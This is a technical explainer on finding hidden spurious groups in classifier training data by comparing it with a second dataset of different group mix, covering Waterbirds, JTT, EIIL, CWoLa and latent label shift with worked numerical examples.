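# Finding hidden spurious groups by comparing training data with a second dataset that has a different group mix

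## Spurious correlations, hidden groups and the case for a second dataset

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A classifier that learns such a link can score well on test data from the same source but fail where the link is missing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a neural network for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific markers in the chest X-rays and little on the lungs. The markers helped it predict pneumonia because the rate of the disease differed between hospitals.

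The examples that break the spurious correlation are usually few, and nobody has marked them. One way to find them is to compare the training data with a second dataset that contains the same kinds of examples in different proportions. The reasons for using a second dataset are easiest to see in a benchmark where the hidden groups are known.

### Waterbirds and its relatives

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation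 Requires Preciser Group Inference*, give the counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird's shape is a *core feature*, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same across datasets. The background is a *spurious attribute*, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *group* is all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups, one per cell of the table. Their proportions are the dataset's *group mix*. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*. Sorting the training images by background alone would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 correctly, or 95%.

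Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 training images, have little effect on that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data, with the groups weighted as in training. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest value of P(f(x) = y | g) across the groups g, was 60.0%. The network had fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the problem was how well it generalized to new images.

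CelebA and CivilComments also recur in this literature. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. The 162,770 training photographs include 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, while the non-blond majority divides almost evenly between the sexes, so gender is informative mainly within the blond class. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity in the training data is correlated with the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or race. The usual evaluation combines eight identities with the two labels, which gives 16 overlapping groups.

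Coloured MNIST is the hardest of these datasets. It shows handwritten digits in red or green, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Its makers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. In the version that Han and Zou use, colour matches the class in 80% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Their ERM model scored 12.9% on the test set, far below chance.

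If the group of every training example is recorded, methods such as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) can help by minimizing the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. But this requires knowing the spurious attribute and annotating the whole training set for it. Delzer and Bender concluded that manual annotation is often infeasible. They also tried an automated tool that clusters maps of the image regions behind a model's decisions, but it struggled when the minority groups were very small. Researchers are therefore interested in *group inference*, which means predicting each training example's group when no group labels exist.

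### Inferring groups from the training set alone

The simplest approach treats the examples an ERM model gets wrong as the minority. In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data), collect the training examples it misclassifies into an "error set", and then train a second model on data in which each of those examples is repeated many times. JTT depends on when the first model stops training. A network tends to fit the easy pairing first, so an early model classifies landbirds on land correctly but gets the exceptions wrong. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an ERM network correctly classified 7.1% of the worst group's training images after one epoch and all of them after 300, when there were no mistakes left to collect.

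JTT raises worst-group accuracy, but its error set is an imprecise guide to which examples belong to minority groups. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (its recall for that group), but they made up only 19.1% of the set (its precision). Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, which implies that the set held about 260 images and missed more than half of the landbirds on water. Around half of its images were waterbirds on water, which is a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance explains this, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data and an early model tends to misclassify them on any background. Including these images still helped, since removing them from the error set lowered the final model's worst-group accuracy by six points.

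Someone also has to choose when to stop training the first model. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when the first one trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse with fewer or more. Liu and colleagues chose the setting using a validation set whose groups they knew. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful, because its designers spread each kind of bird equally over the two backgrounds. In practice, a validation set often has the same skew as the training set, and Delzer and Bender found that tuning became unreliable with so few minority examples.

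Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel take a different route in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), whose method has the abbreviation EIIL. Invariant learning looks for features that predict the label equally well in every "environment", an environment being a part of the data with its own circumstances of collection. It normally needs to know the environments. EIIL makes them up, by searching for the split of the training data that violates invariance as badly as possible. The search starts from a fixed reference model φ, usually an ERM model. Each training example i receives a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e; *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes experiments with two environments. The loss in environment e is then

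Rₑ(φ, q) = (1/N) Σ qᵢ(e) ℓ(φ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and, as Han and Zou set it out in their conference slides, the search adjusts the probabilities to make the gradient of this loss as large as possible. A large gradient means that the reference model is far from the best one for that environment. Suppose that the reference model goes by background. Then the worst split puts the birds on their usual backgrounds into one environment and the exceptions into the other, and that is the division one wants. A second stage trains a robust model on the inferred environments.

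*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that its method, EIIL, finds useful environments only when the reference model relies on the spurious feature. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) varied the strength of the features in a synthetic task with one core and one spurious feature, both noisy. When the core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time and the spurious one about 95%, EIIL's accuracy on the least favourable test set was 59.4%, against 7.6% for ERM. When the core feature was the stronger, at 90% against about 85%, EIIL fell to 16.8%, while ERM reached 57.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to EIIL's first stage, where nothing guarantees that the reference model learns only the spurious feature. A user with only the training data cannot tell which setting applies.

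Group inference can also be harder when the network learns the spurious feature later. In Waterbirds and CelebA, it learns the spurious features very early. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces two versions of a dataset with four classes and 16 groups. In one, the spurious feature varies little and is learned quickly. In the other, it varies more and is learned later, though still before the true class features. The paper concludes that group inference works less well in the slow case. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the fast feature and 55.8% with the slow one, and the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy grew from 21.6 to 33.0 points. SPARE, another method that infers groups from a reference model, also did worse. A baseline that balances the true groups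 improved from 64.4% to 69.9%, which suggests that the slow feature is harder to find but no harder to correct for once found. But EIIL's worst-group accuracy hardly changed, and its gap narrowed. The finding is therefore solid for methods that infer groups from early mistakes, but not for every method that starts from a reference model.

### Why one dataset may not settle the question

Lin and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how much a cleverer search through the training data can help. Their example has a binary label Y and two binary features, X₁ and X₂, in data pooled from two equally large environments. In the pooled data, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ agrees in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Two different data-generating processes produce exactly these percentages.

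In the first history, X₁ is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. X₂ is spurious and agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, which averages to 85% in the pooled data. In the second history, X₂ is the core feature and agrees 85% of the time in every environment, while X₁ is spurious and agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, which averages to 75%. In both histories, the pooled probability that both features agree with the label is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and the probabilities of the other three combinations also match. No procedure that uses only the pooled inputs and labels can distinguish the two histories, however much data it has.

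The general theorem assumes that the data come from several unrecorded environments and that the core features are the direct causes of the label. For any such joint distribution of inputs and labels, provided the joint distribution of the spurious features and the label is not zero, one can construct another set of "core" features that includes some of the truly spurious features and, with suitable noise, generates the same distribution.

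JTT and EIIL can still succeed on a given problem despite this result, but their success depends on some assumption beyond the data, such as that an ERM model relies mostly on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with a variant of coloured MNIST in which colour is the core feature and the digit's shape is the spurious one, as in the second history above. EIIL scored 67.2% on the original's test set and 17.8% on the variant's, while ERM scored 14.5% and 80.1%. Invariant risk minimization, which was given the true environments, did reasonably well on both (66.4% and 84.7%).

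The last method can work if it has information from outside the pool of inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues propose getting it from a variable that accompanies each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. The variable must allow splits of the data across which each spurious feature's relation to the label changes, and no split based on it may change the relation between the core features and the label. Lin and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, these two requirements are necessary and sufficient. EIIL violates the second requirement because it can assign every example separately, so a split can sort examples by their labels and make even a core feature look unstable.

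### A second dataset, in numbers

The dataset an example came from can be a variable of this kind. Suppose we have, besides the training set, a second dataset of *comparison data*, which contains the same groups in a different mix, with no group labels and perhaps no class labels. Nobody can then move individual examples between the two datasets to suit a hypothesis, and if a property's relation to the label differs between them, that property is spurious.

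A small example makes this concrete. Label and attribute are binary, the core feature always equals the label, and each dataset has 1,000 examples.

| Label | Attribute | Core feature | Training data | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 300 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 450 | 300 |

The share of examples whose attribute matches the label is the dataset's *spurious ratio*. It is (450 + 450)/1,000 = 90% in the training data and (300 + 300)/1,000 = 60% in the comparison data. The core feature matches the label in all 1,000 examples of each dataset. Both datasets have 500 examples of each label and 500 of each attribute value, so counting labels or attribute values separately would reveal no difference. The datasets differ only in how attribute values and labels are paired. Among examples with attribute 1, the share with label 1 is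 450/500 = 0.9 in the training data and 300/500 = 0.6 in the comparison data.

The training column alone would leave room for doubt about which feature is core, even though one predicts the label perfectly and the other does not. The 1,000 training examples would look the same if the attribute determined the label with a 10% error rate and the "core feature" were a tag someone added to each picture after labelling it. The comparison column rules this out, at least if the attribute's error rate is assumed to be fixed, because the rate there is 40%.

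In a real problem, the attribute column is missing and the inputs are images or sentences rather than binary features. Han and Zou's method, Group Inference via data Comparison (GIC), therefore trains a classifier to predict the attribute. The classifier is trained so that its predictions are associated with the label in the training data, but that association changes in the comparison data.

To use this idea, practitioners first need to work out whether a given difference in group mix is enough to reveal the groups, and then where to find data with such a difference. They then train an attribute classifier or, in a related approach, several models that disagree on unlabelled data. They need to check the inferred groups before using them to train a robust model.

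## When a difference in group mix reveals the groups

A difference in group mix can reveal hidden groups only if it changes the distribution of inputs. Within a single class, each dataset is a mixture of the same two groups in different proportions. A classifier that learns to tell the two datasets apart will, in the ideal case, also sort the examples by group. Particle physicists proved this and use it on collider data, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on hidden spurious groups.

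### One class as a mixture of two groups

In class 1 of the running example, the minority group (attribute 0) makes up 10% of the training examples and 40% of the comparison examples. Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probability densities of the inputs x in the minority and the majority. The training density t(x) and the comparison density c(x) are then

t(x) = 0.1 p₀(x) + 0.9 p₁(x),

c(x) = 0.4 p₀(x) + 0.6 p₁(x).

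The same p₀ and p₁ appear in both lines. This is the central assumption: the groups change in size but not in appearance.

Now suppose that someone trains a *dataset classifier*, which guesses whether a class-1 example came from the training or the comparison data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best score for separating two distributions is their likelihood ratio. For any share of comparison examples that one wants to catch, a cut on this score lets through the fewest training examples. The best score for the datasets is therefore r(x) = c(x)/t(x), and the best score for the groups is L(x) = p₀(x)/p₁(x). Dividing the top and bottom of r by p₁ connects the two:

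r = (0.4 L + 0.6) / (0.1 L + 0.9).

The derivative of r with respect to L is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.1 L + 0.9)², which is always positive. So r rises whenever L rises, and ranking the examples by either score gives the same order. The best classifier for telling the datasets apart is therefore also the best one for telling the groups apart, even though it is trained without group labels.

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved this for any two mixtures whose shares differ. They wanted to train classifiers on real collisions from the Large Hadron Collider, which carry no labels, because simulated collisions carry the simulation's errors. Their method, CWoLa, labels every example with the dataset it came from and trains an ordinary classifier on those labels. It doesn't require knowing the shares. The two datasets don't have to be dominated by different groups,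 although the textbook *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describes the method as assuming this. In class 1, the majority dominates both datasets, and the ranking still holds. If the minority were rarer in the comparison data than in the training data, the ranking would be reversed.

If an image could only belong to the minority, L is infinite and r is 0.4/0.1 = 4. If it could only belong to the majority, L is zero and r is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. When both datasets have equal weight, an ideal dataset classifier outputs r/(1 + r) as the probability of "comparison data", which is 0.8 for the minority image and 0.4 for the majority image. We can treat the dataset's name as a noisy group label that is "comparison" for 80% of minority examples and 40% of majority examples. Metodiev and colleagues point out that learning from mixtures and learning from randomly flipped labels are mathematically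 the same problem.

Because the label is so noisy, a dataset classifier can separate the groups perfectly and still score poorly at telling the datasets apart. Suppose it assigns every minority example to the comparison data and every majority example to the training data. It then classifies 40% of the comparison examples and 90% of the training examples correctly, for a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the two) of 65%. No classifier can do better here. In general, the ceiling is 50% plus half the difference between the minority's shares in the two datasets. Han and Zou illustrate comparison data with a group whose share goes from 10% to 20%, which gives a ceiling of 55%. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbirds in the training set and half of those in the validation set, so the ceiling among waterbirds is 72.5%.

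| Case | Minority share, training and comparison | r, minority | r, majority | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zou's illustration | 10%, 20% | 2.0 | 0.89 | 55% |
| Class 1 of the running example | 10%, 40% | 4.0 | 0.67 | 65% |
| Waterbirds, with the validation set as comparison data | 5%, 50% | 9.9 | 0.53 | 72% |

Han and Zou also report that GIC works on CelebA and CivilComments, where the training and comparison data have very similar group mixes. By the arithmetic above, comparing the datasets reveals little about the groups there. GIC's other requirement, a strong association with the label in the training data, probably explains much of its success on these datasets.

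The theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which is only reachable with unlimited data, so Metodiev and colleagues tested finite samples. In a toy problem with one measurement per example, they drew 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples from each of two mixtures. CWoLa did badly when there were few examples or when the shares were close together, and otherwise came close to a classifier trained on the true labels. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish particle jets that start from a quark from those that start from a gluon. With 150,000 training examples and quark shares of 80% and 20%, CWoLa performed about as well as training on pure samples. Those shares are much further apart than 40% and 10%, and 150,000 examples is far more than one class of Waterbirds contains. The mixtures were also made by shuffling pure samples together, so each kind of jet was certain to look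 the same in both.

### From a ranking to groups

Assigning images to groups requires choosing a cutoff in the ranking. One natural choice is r = 1, where the dataset classifier outputs 0.5. It corresponds to L = 1, where an image is equally typical of both groups, and it can be found without knowing the group shares. But the majority is nine times as large as the minority in the training data, so a training image at this cutoff has only a 10% chance of being a minority example. The chance reaches 50% at L = 9, where r is 4.2/1.8, or about 2.3, and finding that point requires knowing the shares.

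Metodiev and colleagues suggest measuring the classifier on two small samples whose shares are known. Suppose that 18% of the class-1 training examples and 42% of the class-1 comparison examples score above some cut. Write a for the fraction of the minority above the cut and b for the fraction of the majority. Then

0.18 = 0.1 a + 0.9 b and 0.42 = 0.4 a + 0.6 b,

which gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The cut catches 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. Yet half of the training examples above it belong to the majority, because 10% of a group nine times as large comes to the same number.

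The groups' shares can sometimes be calculated from the scores. If the highest value of r is 4 and the lowest is 2/3, and those values come from images that could only belong to one group, then the minority's comparison share is four times its training share, and the majority's is two thirds of its training share. Both are true only if the minority makes up 10% of the training data and 40% of the comparison data. This result depends on the assumption that those images could only belong to one group. A different minority group, in which a fifth of the images look exactly like majority images, would produce the same two datasets with shares of 12.5% and 50%. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) notes that a condition of this kind, called irreducibility, cannot in general be verified from the unlabelled mixtures alone. The ranking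 of the images is safer to rely on than the shares, since it is the same for both versions of the minority group.

### The conditions and how to check them

The argument holds only if there is enough data, the minority's share differs between the datasets, the features show the attribute, every group to be found occurs in the data, each group looks the same in both datasets, and nothing else has changed.

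If the minority's share is 10% in both datasets, r equals 1 for every image and cannot reveal the groups. *Boosting mono-jet searches with model-agnostic machine learning* (2022), which applies CWoLa to a search for new particles, likewise notes that without a difference in composition, the classifier can do no better than guess. The direct check is to train a classifier to tell the datasets apart and measure its accuracy on images it has not seen. This has to be done within each class, because a difference in class balance alone can raise the accuracy. With 200 unseen images from each dataset, guessing scores 50%, give or take about 2.5 points. An accuracy of 65% would stand out, while 55% would be hard to distinguish from luck.

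If the comparison data have class labels, an ERM model's errors provide a second clue. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect of a change in mix on a model's average error depends on how far the shares move, how much the groups' errors differ, and whether the harder groups' share grows. Suppose the model gets 40% of the minority and 5% of the majority wrong. Its error within class 1 is then 8.5% on new images with the training mix and 19% on the comparison data. This increase is consistent with a larger minority share, though a blurrier camera could also cause it. The baseline must come from held-out images because a network can fit its training images perfectly.

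The features also have to show the attribute. A dataset classifier often works on features from an existing network, and if that network discards the background, p₀ and p₁ are identical and r is again 1 everywhere. More often, the attribute will be partly visible. If the features indicate the correct background 80% of the time in both groups, r drops from 4 to 0.44/0.26, or about 1.7, for class-1 images that appear to be in the minority. The best balanced accuracy falls from 65% to 59%, and only 31% of the training images that appear to be in the minority really are. Before concluding that two datasets have the same mix, it helps to label the attribute by hand on a hundred or so images and check whether a simple classifier can predict it from the features, because an invisible attribute and an unchanged share both produce chance accuracy.

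The mathematics still holds if the minority is absent from one of the two datasets. If it is absent from the comparison data, r is 0 for the minority and 1.1 for the majority, so the ranking still works but puts the minority lowest, and the dataset classifier's balanced accuracy can be at most 55%. If the minority is absent from the training data, the classifier may find it in the comparison data, but there are no training examples to assign to it. This case appears as a cluster of comparison images with scores near 1 and no training images nearby. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) addresses this case, with one of four groups missing from the training data, but its solution requires an observed attribute, which a user with hidden groups does not have.

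Metodiev and colleagues also restrict the theorem to two groups per class. If the attribute has three values, each class contains three groups, and two of them may have the same ratio of comparison share to training share. The dataset classifier would then give both groups the same score. This seems likely in CivilComments, which has many overlapping identities.

The assumption that each group looks the same in both datasets can fail in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose that photographers took 50 of the 450 majority images in the training data at dusk, and 200 of the 300 in the comparison data. The dusk images then make up 10% of the class in one dataset and 40% in the other, the same shares as the minority. Both groups therefore have an r of 4, and the top of the ranking contains 50 minority images and 50 dusk images from the majority. More data from these two sources would not separate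 them. Metodiev and colleagues face a similar difficulty in physics, where quark jets from different types of collision are not quite the same.

Someone looking through the 100 bird pictures would probably spot the dusk photographs. In data that people find harder to read, a third dataset may help. Dusk images and minority images happen to increase by the same factor between these two datasets, but are unlikely to do so again in a third. Metodiev and colleagues also suggest using more than two mixtures to detect such effects.

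The last condition rules out changes that affect every group at once. If the comparison data come from another hospital, a dataset classifier can use hospital-specific markers, like those in the chest X-rays of the previous section, to identify the source of almost every image. Training images from every group then score near 0, and their ranking is mostly noise. *Boosting mono-jet searches with model-agnostic machine learning* explains that CWoLa responds to every difference in the features it receives. A new hospital also changes how each group looks, but it produces different symptoms from the dusk photographs and needs its own check.

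The ceiling on balanced accuracy helps check whether the datasets differ only in group mix. If they did, a balanced accuracy of 95% within a class would require the minority's share to differ by at least 90 percentage points. Few real pairs of datasets differ that much, so such a high score almost certainly means that something else changed. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) searches tables for sets of people in which a recorded outcome, such as heart disease, differs between two populations. It does not look for hidden groups of different sizes, but it does require every combination of features to have some chance of occurring in both populations. The equivalent requirement for a dataset classifier is that its ideal output stays away from 0 and 1. Many outputs near those extremes suggest that the camera or hospital differs, or that a group is missing from one dataset.

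### Latent label shift

Finding more hidden groups requires more datasets. Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, study how to find k hidden classes in unlabelled data from r datasets, where each class looks the same in every dataset but its share changes. Their principle is that elements which "shift together group together". In their example, caterpillars and butterflies look nothing alike, but if they are common and scarce in the same places, an observer might conclude that they belong to the same category. The principle can mislead when two unrelated things happen to shift together, as in the dusk photographs.

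Their algorithm, Discriminate-Discretize-Factorize-Adjust (DDFA), is named after its four steps. Class 1 of the running example is small enough to illustrate each step, with its two groups as the hidden classes.

1. *Discriminate.* Train a dataset classifier on the pooled examples. For each example it outputs one probability per dataset. In class 1, the ideal output is 0.2 for training and 0.8 for comparison if the example is in the minority, and 0.6 and 0.4 if it is in the majority.
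2. *Discretize.* Cluster the examples by these outputs, using at least k clusters. Two images fall into the same cluster if they have similar chances of coming from each dataset, even if they look different. Class 1 yields one cluster at (0.2, 0.8) and another at (0.6, 0.4).
3. *Factorize.* Count what fraction of each dataset falls into each cluster, and split the resulting table into a product of two tables with no negative entries. One contains the share of each hidden class in each dataset, and the other describes how each hidden class spreads over the clusters. In class 1 each cluster contains one group, so the fractions are already the shares: 10% and 90% in training, 40% and 60% in comparison.
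4. *Adjust.* Use the shares to turn the dataset classifier's output into class probabilities for each example. Suppose that an unclear image has a 0.6 probability of coming from the comparison data. This is halfway between 0.4 and 0.8, so the image has a 50% chance of being in the minority, if one does not know its dataset. Knowing the dataset changes the answer to 25% for a training image and 67% for a comparison image.

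The third step is the same problem as topic modelling, which infers the topics of a collection of documents from their word counts. Datasets correspond to documents, hidden classes to topics, and inputs to words. Topic models often rely on "anchor words", which occur in only one topic, and Roberts and colleagues similarly assume that each hidden class has some inputs that occur only in that class.

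They prove that the data determine the hidden classes if the number of classes is known and four conditions hold. There must be at least as many datasets as classes. The table of each class's share of each dataset must have full rank, which means that no class's shares across the datasets are a weighted sum of the other classes' shares. All datasets must have equal weight, which resampling can ensure. Each class must have an anchor region, a set of inputs that occur only in that class and have at least some minimum probability. The data then determine the share of every class in every dataset and the class probabilities of every example, but not the names of the classes.

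For class 1, the table of shares has the rows (0.1, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.6). Its determinant is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3, so it has full rank, and two datasets are enough for two groups. If the minority's share were the same in both datasets, the determinant would be zero. For the shares to be unique, each group also needs an anchor region, meaning images that the other group lacks. This requirement rules out the earlier alternative minority group, with shares of 12.5% and 50%.

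The proof assumes a perfect dataset classifier. Roberts and colleagues have no guarantee that the clustering step finds the anchor regions when the classifier is noisy, and no bound on how much data their algorithm, DDFA, needs. They therefore tested DDFA on image benchmarks divided into artificial datasets with different class shares, and compared it with SCAN, which groups images by visual similarity. On CIFAR-20, a collection of small photographs in 20 classes, DDFA reached 80.7% accuracy with 20 datasets, against 44.5% for SCAN, when most classes were concentrated in a few datasets. When the classes were spread more evenly, DDFA fell to 35.5% and SCAN scored 43.8%. On ImageNet-50, with 50 classes and 50 datasets, SCAN was more accurate at every setting. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since only DDFA uses information about which dataset an image came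 from.

The result depended heavily on good features. The 80.7% came from a dataset classifier that started from SCAN's trained network, and the figure fell to 54.9% when the classifier started from random weights.

The experiment closest to class 1 used photographs of two species of moth or butterfly in two datasets. Each species included caterpillars and adults, so visual similarity was a poor guide to species. Roberts and colleagues redrew each species' share of each dataset for each of five runs and published one example draw for each level of difficulty. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common species in each dataset, computed from the example draw.

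| Example shares of one species in the two datasets | DDFA | SCAN | Guessing the more common species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, 65% | 94.7% | 58.9% | 74% |
| 37%, 6% | 72.5% | 59.1% | 78.5% |
| 42%, 25% | 67.6% | 60.1% | 66.5% |

DDFA beat SCAN in all three cases. But once the difference in shares was around 30 points, as in class 1, DDFA's accuracy was no better than this simple guess. The comparison is rough, because the shares varied between runs and the middle result has a standard deviation of 13 points. Still, it suggests that a difference that is large enough in theory can be too small in practice, at least for this algorithm.

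### Four groups and two datasets

The full running example has four groups, so the theorem would require four datasets if all the data were unlabelled. With only two datasets, both minority groups have r = 4 and both majority groups have r = 2/3. A dataset classifier can therefore tell usual pairings from unusual ones, but it gives the same score to a landbird on water and a waterbird on land.

If both datasets have class labels, splitting each dataset by label gives four smaller datasets, as many as there are groups. The table of shares then consists of two blocks, one per class, and each block has a nonzero determinant. This is the same as treating each class separately, as in the derivation above.

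If only the training data have labels, the split produces three datasets: training examples with label 0, training examples with label 1, and all comparison examples. The theorem requires at least four, so it does not apply. The task may still be possible, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient and Roberts and colleagues do not claim that they are all necessary. In the running example, the score and the label together identify all four groups. For instance, a training image with r = 4 and label 1 must be in class 1's minority.

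But the dataset classifier's task is harder in this setting. Within one class it only has to recognize the attribute, but across both classes it must learn which *combinations* of attribute and core feature are unusual, since neither differs in frequency on its own. Filling in the missing labels with an ERM model's predictions is also risky, because these are most often wrong for the minority groups.

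### How close existing work comes to spurious groups

The closest application of the mixture assumption to spurious correlations uses known groups. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) treat each pair of label and attribute as a single label and assume that only the shares of these pairs change between datasets. They train a classifier to predict the pair, using group labels for the training data, and then estimate the shares in an unlabelled target dataset. Starting from the training shares, they reweight each target example's group probabilities to match the current shares, average them to get new shares, and repeat. Because the classifier learns from labelled examples of each group, one unlabelled target dataset is enough for any number of groups.

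Sun and colleagues compared the adapted models with models that ignore the spurious attribute on coloured MNIST and on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. The adapted models did better when the attribute and label were strongly correlated in the target data, in either direction. This is some evidence that the assumption of fixed appearance is useful outside toy examples, although Sun and colleagues warn that their method is unlikely to help when the inputs change in ways that the groups do not explain. They also describe a method by Jiang and Veitch that makes the same assumption and does not require the attribute in training. But that method needs several training datasets, and it learns a classifier that works across them instead of assigning examples to groups.

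Roberts and colleagues tried DDFA on Waterbirds and report "some reasonable results". They left out the numbers because they could not get SCAN to work well enough on that dataset for a fair comparison.

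## Choosing or constructing the comparison data

Comparison data must contain the same groups as the training data in a different mix. The usual random split does not provide this, because the mix in each part differs only by chance. Suitable data might be a validation set that someone balanced on purpose, or data from deployment, another site or another period. If neither is available, a practitioner can draw a deliberately uneven sample from the training data.

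### A validation set with class labels

Most projects already have a labelled validation set for choosing settings, so using it as comparison data requires no extra data. Whether its group mix differs from the training set's depends on how it was built. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. *ExMap* (2024), which infers groups from heatmaps of the image regions behind a model's decisions, lists the group counts for each split of Waterbirds and CelebA and notes that CelebA's official splits are probably random. *Mind the GAP* (2024), another paper on group robustness, gives the same counts as *ExMap* for both datasets.

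| Class and its minority | Share in training data | Share in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 of 1,113 (5%) | 133 of 266 (50%) |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 of 3,682 (5%) | 466 of 933 (50%) |
| CelebA: blond men among blonds | 1,387 of 24,267 (5.7%) | 182 of 3,056 (6.0%) |
| Coloured MNIST, Han and Zou's version: unusual colour | 20% | 50% |
| Coloured MNIST, *ExMap*'s version: unusual colour | 485 of 50,000 (1.0%) | 94 of 10,000 (0.9%) |

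The difference in CelebA is no larger than chance would produce in a sample of 3,056 faces. A validation set drawn at random from a project's training data will likewise differ from it only by chance. Only one of the two versions of coloured MNIST has a validation set that could reveal the groups, so a benchmark's name is not enough to determine whether its validation set is suitable.

Using the validation set as comparison data makes it less reliable for choosing settings, because a method may score higher on images that helped it find the groups than on new ones. One remedy is to split the validation set in half, but Waterbirds has only 133 validation images of waterbirds on land. With about 66 of them left for evaluation, an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of more than four percentage points. Han and Zou use the whole validation set both to infer the groups and to choose settings,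 and they use its group labels to decide when to stop training the final model. GIC's reported accuracies therefore depend on some group labels, even though it infers the groups without them.

### Checking published group mixes

Han and Zou's proportions for Waterbirds do not match the dataset's group counts, including the training counts that they themselves report, so it is worth counting the groups in a dataset before relying on published proportions.

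| | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, as published | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Training, from the counts | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Validation, as published | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| Validation, from the counts | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Han and Zou loaded the dataset from a standard software library, so the mistakes probably affect their description of it but not their results. But the mistakes would mislead anyone who wanted to know how much the two datasets must differ for GIC to work. According to the published proportions, 43% of the waterbirds in the training data have land backgrounds, compared with 50% in the validation data. That would mean GIC succeeded with a difference of 7 percentage points, but the real difference is 45.

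For coloured MNIST, Han and Zou list five proportions for the four groups of the comparison data. *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, describes the Waterbirds validation and test sets as equally distributed across the four groups, but these sets are balanced only within each class, and waterbirds make up just 22% of the images.

### Unlabelled data from testing or deployment

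Unlabelled data is cheap to collect, and it may come from a wider range of circumstances than the training data. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) gives the examples of scraping the web and passively collecting inputs while a model is in use. A photographer who wanted clear training pictures of gulls may have gone to the coast, while users of a bird identification app also photograph gulls in car parks. This wider range gives some reason to expect a different group mix, but doesn't guarantee it.

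Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, look for groups of patients on whom a medical image classifier does badly. In one experiment, they simulated a different mix in the test data alone by adding artifacts, such as a hospital tag, to chest X-rays. At the strongest setting, they tagged 80% of the X-rays with the disease and 20% of those without it in both the training and validation data. In the test data, they tagged half of the X-rays with the disease and half of those without it. The change in the tag's relation to the disease would therefore show up if the training data were compared with the test data, but not with the validation data.

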